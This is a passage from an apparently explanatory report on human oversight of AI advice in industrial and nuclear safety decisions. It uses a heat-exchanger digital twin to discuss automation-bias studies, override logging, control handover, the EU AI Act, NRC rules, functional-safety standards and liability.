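Bye uses Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction between "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency. Seeing into the twin would mean following how it turns sensor readings into a corrosion rate. Reactor operators can do this with older equipment. According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, they can memorise its logic circuits and readily notice when one isn't working as expected. Bye doesn't expect seeing-into transparency from AI, but thinks a system might still give the reasons for its conclusion, which is seeing-through transparency. For the exchanger, those reasons are the measured thickness, the estimated monthly loss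 and the limit.

The second kind is more useful to the engineer, who can check each of those figures. But giving a reason risks making a recommendation more convincing without making it easier to judge.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

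In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that AI explanations improved people's accuracy on verbal logic problems but not on visual puzzles. In the visual puzzles, 27 people answered 37.0% correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but left their accuracy at 48.8%. In a separate experiment on verbal logic, people scored 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. The AI itself was right 60% of the time, so the explanations helped people do better than the AI alone, although people still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

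The difference may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. This can't fully explain it, because explanations written by human experts raised the logic score only to 55.5%. Showing the model's probabilities had no clear effect in either task, so the range in the exchanger's table will help only if the engineer uses it in a calculation.

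In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations also drew schedulers' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The schedulers accepted about as much advice as before. For the exchanger, the explanation should therefore appear next to the thickness readings and the chloride record, with each claim linked to the figure that supports it.

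### Who judges first?

The simplest arrangement is to show the expert the model's recommendation at once, but this can lead even experienced people away from a correct judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

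People often adopt part of a recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathology on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.51, so people moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. They did so whether its advice made their own estimate better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure. If the integrity engineer would have allowed the exchanger one more month, moving halfway towards the twin's three months would give two months, which is longer than the six weeks the wall would last at the highest corrosion rate.

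A plant can instead ask the engineer to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start accepted 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who made a provisional diagnosis first accepted 65%. At least a third of the flags were wrong by the majority verdict of other radiologists, so agreeing less was not necessarily a mistake.

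Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's feedback doesn't stop people from being swayed by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays themselves before getting the feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

Recording a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three kinds with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results when the AI was wrong were:

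| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people had lost because of the wrong advice. Across all questions, though, the two groups with AI did about equally well (56% and 57%), which implies that forcing also made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

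### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a larger change called evaluative AI, in which the software helps people find plausible options and gives evidence for and against each one they want to examine. It doesn't need to recommend any of them. GridOptions, the tool for electricity control rooms that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, uses this idea. For the exchanger, the engineer would see the evidence for and against running it, stopping it and inspecting it.

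Experiments have had mixed results on whether people decide better when they see a model's evidence without its prediction. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), 302 people judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price, using a model set up to be wrong half the time. When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction followed it in 74% of cases, while people who saw evidence about all three prices but no prediction made the same wrong choice in 53%. When the model was right, people who saw only the evidence chose a different answer in 24% of cases, compared with 18% for those who saw the prediction. Using the evidence alone took people no longer.

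Hiding the recommendation was not enough by itself. People who saw evidence about only the model's preferred price chose a different price in 41% of the cases where the model was correct. Evidence for all the prices also misled people in a follow-up, where the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price and everyone who saw it all chose that price.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In its experiment, 375 people estimated whether someone earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against did no better than those who saw a recommendation, and they took 52 seconds per case instead of 41. Only 63% opened both kinds of evidence in every case. In the house-price experiment, the evidence was already on the screen, which may explain part of the difference between the results.

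How useful the format is also depends on the model's error rate. In the house-price experiment, evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and increased departures from right ones by 6.6. If the effects stayed the same and all mistakes cost the same, evidence would be better only when the share of wrong recommendations, w, satisfied

0.206 × w > 0.066 × (1 − w)

which means that w has to be above about 24%. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, evidence would prevent about 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and cause about 63. It would still be worthwhile if following wrong advice cost more than about six times as much as rejecting good advice. A leak of flammable liquid could easily cost more than six times as much as a two-day inspection.

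For the exchanger, the plant should probably show the engineer the measurements and the evidence for each option, ask for an estimate, and only then reveal any recommendation. This might add ten minutes, which is acceptable for a decision about three months but too slow for an operator whose tank will collapse in three minutes.

### When the engineer and the twin disagree

Running the exchanger too long could cause a fire, while stopping it needlessly only loses production, so the procedure should make it easier to stop than to continue:

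1. The integrity engineer can stop the exchanger, or order an inspection, without anyone's approval.
2. If the twin recommends stopping and the engineer wants to continue, a second integrity engineer has to agree. The case for continuing has to include a new measurement or a known fact that explains the warning.
3. While they decide, operators run the exchanger at a lower temperature and test the cooling water every day for the flammable liquid.
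4. If the two engineers disagree, or nobody decides within 72 hours, operators shut the exchanger down.

The second engineer should see the measurements and write down an estimate before hearing the first engineer's view, because people can influence each other as easily as software influences them. At Macondo, an uneasy well site leader insisted on another test but accepted the group's explanation of its result.

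A short delay allows little further corrosion in this case. Even at the highest estimated rate, corrosion removes 0.004 mm in three days, compared with 0.12 mm in three months. The plant still has to check that the temporary arrangement is safe. For example, if operators lowered the exchanger's load by slowing the water, deposits could settle in the tubes and speed up the corrosion.

The engineer should record the following at the time:

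- the twin's version, its finding and the data on the screen
- the estimate made before seeing the recommendation
- the final decision, the reason for it and who agreed
- the temporary arrangement and when it ends
- the date when someone will check the outcome

The log needs accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Otherwise the plant can't find the cases where the twin was wrong and nobody noticed.

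### How to score an override

If the engineer rejects the recommendation and has the tubes replaced now, no one can tell from the log whether the old tubes would have leaked. This is true of any part replaced early, and statisticians call such an outcome censored.

Censoring can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model recommends keeping 100 similar exchangers running. Engineers accept 80 of the recommendations, and two of those exchangers leak. They override the other 20 and replace the tubes, so nobody learns whether the old tubes would have leaked. The model appears to be wrong in 2 of 80 cases, or 2.5%. But it was wrong in 22 of 100 if all 20 would have leaked, and in 2 of 100 if none would have. The log alone shows only that the error rate is between 2% and 22%.

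The usual statistical remedy counts each component for as long as it was in service. The estimated chance of surviving several periods is

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where n is the number still in service in each period and d is the number that fail. Say one of ten exchangers leaks in the first month. Engineers then replace the tubes in four others, and one of the remaining five leaks in the second month. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, while simply counting two leaks in ten would give 80%.

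Even 72% may be far too high. The formula assumes that the removed components were no more likely to fail than those left in place, but engineers try to remove the worst ones. If all four removed components would have leaked in the second month, the true figure was 40%.

A better remedy is to examine the removed tubes. Suppose technicians cut them open and find that the thinnest measured wall is now 1.25 mm. It has lost 0.25 mm in six months, so it would have been about 1.13 mm by the shutdown, which is below the limit, and the override was right. If the wall were 1.36 mm, it would have been about 1.29 mm at the shutdown, and the exchanger could have kept running. The override might still have been reasonable, because the engineer knew only the range of possible thinning rates.

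Plants should also be slow to rank engineers by their override logs. If 12 of an engineer's 20 overrides prove right, the long-run success rate could be from about 36% to 81%, with 95% confidence. By combining several years of cases and sorting them by reason, a plant would learn sooner whether overrides based on new measurements are better than those based on general unease.

### Handing control over and back

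Suppose the plant later lets the twin adjust the flow of cooling water, to keep the tubes below the temperature at which corrosion speeds up. An operator now has to be able to take control from the twin and return it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list six questions for this situation, which the plant could begin by answering as follows:

| The regulators' question | A first answer for the exchanger |
|---|---|
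| How much does the person need to know about the system? | Which valve the twin moves, its limits, and the signs of a leak |
| How do people monitor the AI? | The screen shows predicted and measured temperatures together |
| How does the AI monitor itself? | Software checks for frozen sensors and conditions outside the validated range |
| How does the person or the AI recognise that someone should step in? | An alarm sounds if the two temperatures differ by 5 degrees for ten minutes |
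| How does control pass to the person? | The valve stays where it is until the operator moves it, and the screen shows who has control |
| When and how can the AI take control again? | After someone has found the cause and the operator agrees |

The answers have to be compatible. If the tubes overheat 20 minutes after the water flow fails, and an operator needs 15 minutes to understand the problem and act, an alarm delayed by ten minutes comes too late. The plant would have to shorten the delay to less than five minutes and accept more false alarms. At the air separation plant, operators could take over, but they did so only once the process was already badly upset.

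Returning control to the twin deserves as much care. While the operator is in charge, the twin can keep making predictions without moving the valve. If those predictions match the measured temperatures for several hours, that is some evidence that the problem is over. The regulators also want training to cover how to recognise an AI failure, take over, and restore the system.

### Keeping skill and attention

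An engineer who approves the twin's recommendations for five years may lose the ability to estimate corrosion without it. Bye also worries that people in the next generation who have only ever monitored and reviewed may never have learned the skills they need to step in. The three regulators suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI supports.

Asking engineers for their own estimate first already gives them regular practice. The plant could also have them assess every fourth exchanger without the twin, then compare their results with its output. Operators need simulator sessions without the twin, to test whether they can still do the work, and sessions in which its advice is convincing but based on a frozen sensor, to test whether they notice that something is wrong.

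The mammogram experiment suggests that training shouldn't begin with a long run of correct advice. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions when the wrong ones began. No group saw wrong suggestions early, so the experiment can't show that this would have helped.

The model's real mistakes may be too rare to keep reviewers alert. If 1 in 200 recommendations is wrong and an engineer reviews 50 a year, the engineer will meet one mistake every four years on average. Airport security has a similar problem, so some X-ray machines add fictional weapons to the images of passengers' bags and then notify the screener. A plant could similarly insert five false cases a year into each engineer's reviews and reveal each one before anyone acts on it. Five engineers would then face 25 tests a year in total. If they catch 20, the plant can be 95% confident that the detection rate for such cases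 is between about 59% and 93%. The rate for real mistakes is probably lower, because people search harder when they know the plant inserts false cases.

Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea". Because language models sometimes invent things, a plant could deliberately give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them involved. Older laboratory work gives this some support, since people caught more of an automatic system's failures when its reliability varied.

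Deliberately giving operators some bad advice could destroy the trust that makes advice useful. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and the plant replaces another 10% of its advice with bad advice, an operator has to assume that about 11% is wrong. In an emergency, the operator may lose time doubting a correct warning, or follow bad advice that the plant supplied. A plant could use this method in a simulator, or for slow decisions where someone can reveal the deception in time, but should not use it in a live control room.

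### When the twin is retrained

Suppose engineers retrain the twin and its estimate of the corrosion rate falls from 0.025 to 0.018 mm a month. The exchanger's predicted remaining life rises from six months to nearly eleven, although the steel hasn't changed. If the screen shows only the new figure, the integrity engineer may think the tubes are corroding more slowly than before. The plant should show the results of both versions on the same data and explain the difference.

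Engineers can test the new version while the old one stays in service, but Chen and colleagues warn that such tests often use a short run of data in which each reading closely resembles the last. Three weeks of readings might include 30,000 temperatures but describe only one exchanger with one kind of water. They consider it an open problem how much evidence is enough.

A finding that fits recent data well can also be wrong about the cause. For example, less heat passing through the exchanger could result from deposits in the tubes or from reduced water flow, and the two require different repairs.

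The plant should test each new version of the twin on a fixed set of old cases, including ones that earlier versions got wrong and some from outside the validated range. If the training data include past overrides, engineers have to mark those outcomes as censored. The plant should extend the validated range only where it has run new tests. For example, retraining the twin doesn't make its advice reliable for water with 260 mg of chloride until someone has tested it at that level.

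When a plant updates a model, it should tell the people who use it and explain where the two versions differ. An engineer may have learned to correct for the old version's underestimates of corrosion in summer. If the new version has fixed this, the same correction becomes a mistake. The plant should also keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

### Protecting the decision from the schedule

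The twin's recommendation of three more months should make the engineer suspicious, because that is exactly the time until the shutdown. Somebody may have used the twin to check whether the exchanger could last until then, and the answer, based on the central estimate, is "yes". If they had checked how long it could safely run, the answer would have been "between six weeks and fourteen months". The first question was convenient for production, and it removed the uncertainty before the engineer saw the result.

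The plant can reduce this pressure by separating the roles. A production manager can explain what a stop would cost, but shouldn't choose the thickness limit, the twin's values for a leak and for lost production, or the engineer who gives the second opinion. If the manager disagrees with a decision to stop, the appeal should go to a senior engineer who isn't responsible for the unit's output. At Davis-Besse, the regulator's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection, but the agency shelved it.

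If every unplanned shutdown for inspection counts against a unit's production target, engineers will learn to avoid ordering them. The plant could allow for a few in its annual plan, so that ordering one doesn't look like a failure.

Repeated extensions need a limit, because each extra three months may look reasonable when reviewed on its own. The plant should set a maximum time since inspectors last measured the tubes, which nobody can extend without a new measurement. If the shutdown slips by two months, the exchanger will have gone eleven months without a measurement. At the highest estimated thinning rate, the wall would then be 1.06 mm thick.

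## Who answers for the decision, and what do the rules require?

Suppose the integrity engineer accepts the twin's recommendation to keep running the heat exchanger, and a month later it leaks and the resulting fire injures two people. Investigators will want to know who had the authority to decide, who was at fault and who has to pay, and these can be different people.

After the Deepwater Horizon accident, US prosecutors charged BP's two well site leaders, who had the authority to fail the pressure test, with manslaughter. They later dropped those charges. Donald Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution offence and received ten months' probation, and a jury acquitted his colleague, Robert Kaluza. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter. In 2014 a federal judge put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. BP later agreed to pay $20.8 billion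 to settle claims by the US government and five states.

### The person nearest the accident

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in accidents with automated systems, a person often absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame tends to fall on whoever was closest, even if that person had little control over what the automation did.

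*Moral crumple zones*, Memex's newspaper column about Elish's idea, uses the operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as one of its examples. In 1979 a relief valve there stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A panel light went out when the control system sent the valve a command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The operators made serious mistakes, but designers had chosen to display the command to the valve rather than its position.

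The column's other examples include the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's argument draws attention to Uber's decision to have one person watch software for hours, a task people do badly, though it doesn't make the driver innocent.

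Green (2022) makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies assign them. The policies may then do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that justification for public review.

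Green writes about government decisions that affect people, such as who gets bail. A plant usually has a separate safety system, so the reviewer is not its only protection. But the objection applies wherever a plant counts a person's approval as a safeguard without measuring how many errors that person catches.

The best reply to both is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. A named expert also has a reason to resist a manager who wants to continue operations. If a supplier, a project team and a committee share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked.

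### Two minutes and no data

In an invented case that helps test these arguments, the temperature in a chemical reactor starts to rise. A model diagnoses a failing sensor and recommends keeping the reactor running. The operator has two minutes to decide, and the screen shows the recommendation but none of the other temperature readings. The operator accepts the recommendation, but the rise is real and the vessel bursts.

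The operator had the authority to decide, and the log entry will be "accepted by operator". Elish warns about this situation. Green's objection also applies if the plant listed the operator's review as a safeguard in the safety documents it used to justify installing the model. The reply about accountability fails for the diagnosis itself, because an operator who fears blame still can't see readings that are not on the screen.

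There is still a case for holding the operator responsible, because the operator could have stopped the reactor without knowing whether the model was right. If stopping was safe, and the plant had trained operators to stop whenever they couldn't check a finding, carrying on was a mistake for which the operator can fairly be blamed. But if managers had reprimanded the last person who stopped the reactor unnecessarily, those managers bear much of the blame.

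Accountability would do more good if it also covered the people who had months to think about the arrangement:

| Person | What they controlled | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to accept or stop | Carrying on without a check, if stopping was safe and expected |
| Engineer who approved the review | The time allowed and the data on the screen | Counting an impossible check as a safeguard |
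| Production manager | How the plant treats unnecessary stops | Making operators afraid to stop |
| Supplier | The model's tests and access to its data | Hiding readings or overstating the validated range |

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides similar duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant that builds its own twin can be both. The duties below apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

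The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the rule on human oversight, sets out what the provider must make possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
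- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

A stop button alone would therefore not be enough in the two-minute case, because an operator who can't see the other temperatures can hardly notice that the model is wrong. However, the article doesn't set a share of errors that the overseer must catch or a minimum time for a decision, so a provider could supply good displays to a plant that gives operators no time to read them.

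The deployer's duties partly cover that problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also inform workers before using such a system at the workplace. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company pays the fine, which doesn't compensate anyone who was hurt.

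Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would often be too short for a plant. The exchanger's next inspection comes nine months after the last one, and the crack at Palisades grew for 12 years. A plant that deleted its logs after six months couldn't show what the engineer saw, which would hurt an engineer who had made a reasonable decision.

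Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments with human reviewers support this concern. Whether people followed wrong advice depended on when they saw it, how much time they had and what else was on the screen, and a plant controls much of that. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, but an operator who is aware of it may still have only two minutes to decide.

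### When does a plant's AI count as high-risk?

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list's critical infrastructure entry covers safety components that help to run road traffic, digital networks, or supplies of electricity, heating, gas and water. A nuclear power station supplies electricity, so its AI may qualify, but the list doesn't name chemical plants.

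A chemical plant's AI can still become high-risk through the other route, which covers regulated products such as pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this route applies only if the AI is such a product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. An AI system that controls a pressure vessel's protection could therefore qualify, while a digital twin that an engineer consults about the same vessel probably wouldn't.

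Both routes depend on the words "safety component". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples, which are not binding:

| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for monitoring a water supply | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies in electricity grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
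| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | Not high-risk |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | Not high-risk |

A company would probably struggle to tell the two anomaly detectors apart reliably, because an operator who checks an anomaly may well then decide whether to shut down.

The Commission's reason for leaving out the outage warning is also weak. It argues that the system only adds to the control centre's options and that a false warning causes no outage. But the system can also miss a real problem, and operators who have come to rely on its warnings may check the grid less carefully when it gives none. The argument holds only if the plant can show that people would notice the problem without the system.

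If a plant uses a model to screen reactor-head data for cracks before analysts see them, the case for classing the model as a safety component is much stronger than if it serves as a second reader, although the draft examples don't settle the matter.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed what they cover. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

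The Act will not cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model get the same exemption. A plant could therefore install an advisory system in 2027 and use it for years without the duties in Article 26. Retraining might end the exemption if it amounts to a significant design change, which gives plants a bad incentive to keep using an outdated model. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

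The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify. This may tempt a supplier to describe a maintenance model as a way to save money.

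That description will not always keep the model from counting as a safety component, because the amendments retain a second test that covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its stated purpose. In the three regulators' turbine example, a model that cuts maintenance to save money could lead to more emergency shutdowns of the reactor. Whether such an indirect effect "would endanger" anyone is debatable, but the Commission's draft examples suggest that the Commission would usually conclude it does not.

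The amendments move machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

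They do not have to reflect Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled machine will have to design it for human oversight, but the AI Act will not oblige the plant that buys it to appoint competent overseers with authority and support. General law on worker safety still applies and requires employers to train people who use dangerous equipment. This gap still weakens experts' authority, because the buyer decides who watches the machine and how much time they have.

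### Licensed operators in the United States

US nuclear rules give decision authority to individuals. Only someone with an operator's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may manipulate a reactor's controls, defined as equipment that directly affects its power level or its reactivity (how far the chain reaction is from holding steady). Using other equipment that may affect either requires the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve a departure from the plant's licence if the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action would be adequate.

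These rules restrict people, so they do not prohibit automatic equipment such as a shutdown system, which moves control rods without human approval. It is less clear how they apply to a learned model that selects a power level on its own, or to an operator who only confirms that selection.

A nuclear plant's operator doesn't always need permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to install new software. The operator first judges whether the change would have an effect that requires approval, such as "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. This test works well for a pump with a known failure rate but is much harder to apply to a learned model, because regulators have no generally accepted method for calculating how often such a model will fail.

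The older rules also set a minimum number of operators. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on shift. The NRC can accept other arrangements, and in 2021 it agreed with the reactor company NuScale that three licensed operators could run up to 12 small reactors from one control room.

Part 53, a set of rules for new kinds of reactor that the NRC adopted in 2026, makes this flexibility part of the normal process. A company can propose its own staffing but has to support it with an analysis of what people will need to do. If a reactor stays safe without any action by an operator, the company can train and qualify its operators under an approved programme, and the NRC does not license each one.

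The version of the rule that the NRC proposed in 2024 would have let a reactor adjust its output automatically to follow electricity demand, provided that a licensed operator, an automatic control system or a protection system with cautious limits could reject changes that threatened safe operation. This made human approval optional, which is sensible for a reactor that is safe without operators and avoids relying on a person to catch a fault in seconds. But it also leaves fewer people with the experience to notice when the automation is acting on a wrong estimate of the plant's condition.

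The NRC's 2023 strategic plan and the 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and US regulators are not binding rules about AI. The plan describes levels of use, from software that assists people to software that acts without them, but doesn't specify which level is acceptable for which task. The paper offers principles, and a plant can't claim approval just because it followed them.

People disagree about whether this leaves a gap. *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a study by the Southwest Research Institute for the NRC, identified places in the agency's guidance where AI might not fit. Some guides, for instance, assume that a person will carry out an action. Regulators defend the existing rules on the grounds that they require a plant to show that its equipment is safe, whatever technology it contains. The UK's ONR came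 to that view after studying two image-analysis systems.

The regulators are probably right about tools that search documents or mark possible cracks for an analyst, because plants already know how to qualify an inspection procedure. The critics have a stronger case about models used in the control room. Even under a flexible rule, a plant needs to know what evidence would satisfy the requirement, and nobody has yet set that out for a learned model that advises on reactivity.

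### How much credit can a human action claim?

Functional-safety standards are more numerical. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Both grade a safety function by how often it may fail when the plant needs it. The lowest grade allows between 1 and 10 failures per 100 demands, and each higher grade is ten times stricter.

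Under IEC 61508, a person can be part of a safety system, for example by reading a warning and closing a valve. Calculations of how often the system will fail then have to include the person's errors. More often, plants treat the response to an alarm as a separate layer of protection. If the alarm comes from the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 lets the plant claim that this layer reduces risk by a factor of at most 10, so the plant has to assume that the layer fails at least one in ten times it is needed.

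The operator's response earns even that credit only if whatever caused the emergency cannot also disable the alarm, and the operator has a clear instruction, training, and enough time. Many companies require at least ten minutes, and some require much more. The operator with two minutes and no data would normally earn no credit, even if the plant's procedures clearly gave that person the final decision.

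Suppose a dangerous pressure rise occurs once every ten years, and the plant accepts a burst vessel no more than once in 100,000 years. The plant then needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. If it credits the operator with a factor of 10, the automatic safety system has to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. If the operator contributes nothing, the vessel will burst once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the plant accepts.

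A model in the chain can use up the credit too. If the operator learns of the danger only from the model, both have to work:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 − o)

Here m is the chance that the model misses the danger and o is the chance that the operator fails to respond correctly. If m is 6% and o is 10%, the combined chance of failure is 15.4%, which is too high for a credit of 10. To earn that credit with the same model, o could be no more than about 4.3%. Adding the model helps only if the operator still has the ordinary alarm.

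The standards contain little about learned models. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends against using AI to correct faults in any safety function above the lowest grade. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in more detail. It distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that only influences one indirectly, and AI isolated so that it can't affect safety. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include them.

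### Who pays

An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees cause by carelessness at work, so the engineer who approved the exchanger is unlikely to pay the injured workers personally. The company may then try to recover money from the twin's supplier. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew proposed special rules for claims that someone was at fault in using AI, so national law mostly governs those claims.

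The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer, which a plant should consider before retraining a supplier's model. People can claim compensation under the directive for injury and for damage to private property, but not for damage to equipment used only for business, so the plant would have to rely on its contract or insurance for the exchanger.

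Nuclear accidents have different liability rules. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, which many countries apply, the company that runs the plant pays for nuclear damage regardless of fault, and victims generally can't claim from its suppliers. In the United States, victims can sue a supplier, but under the Price-Anderson Act, insurance funded by reactor owners covers whoever is liable.

This spares victims from having to prove whether the software, the sensor or the control-room operator was at fault. It also gives the software's supplier less financial reason to prevent an accident. Under the conventions, a company that has paid for nuclear damage can generally recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. A company that wants its AI supplier to share the risk therefore has to negotiate that before installing the model.
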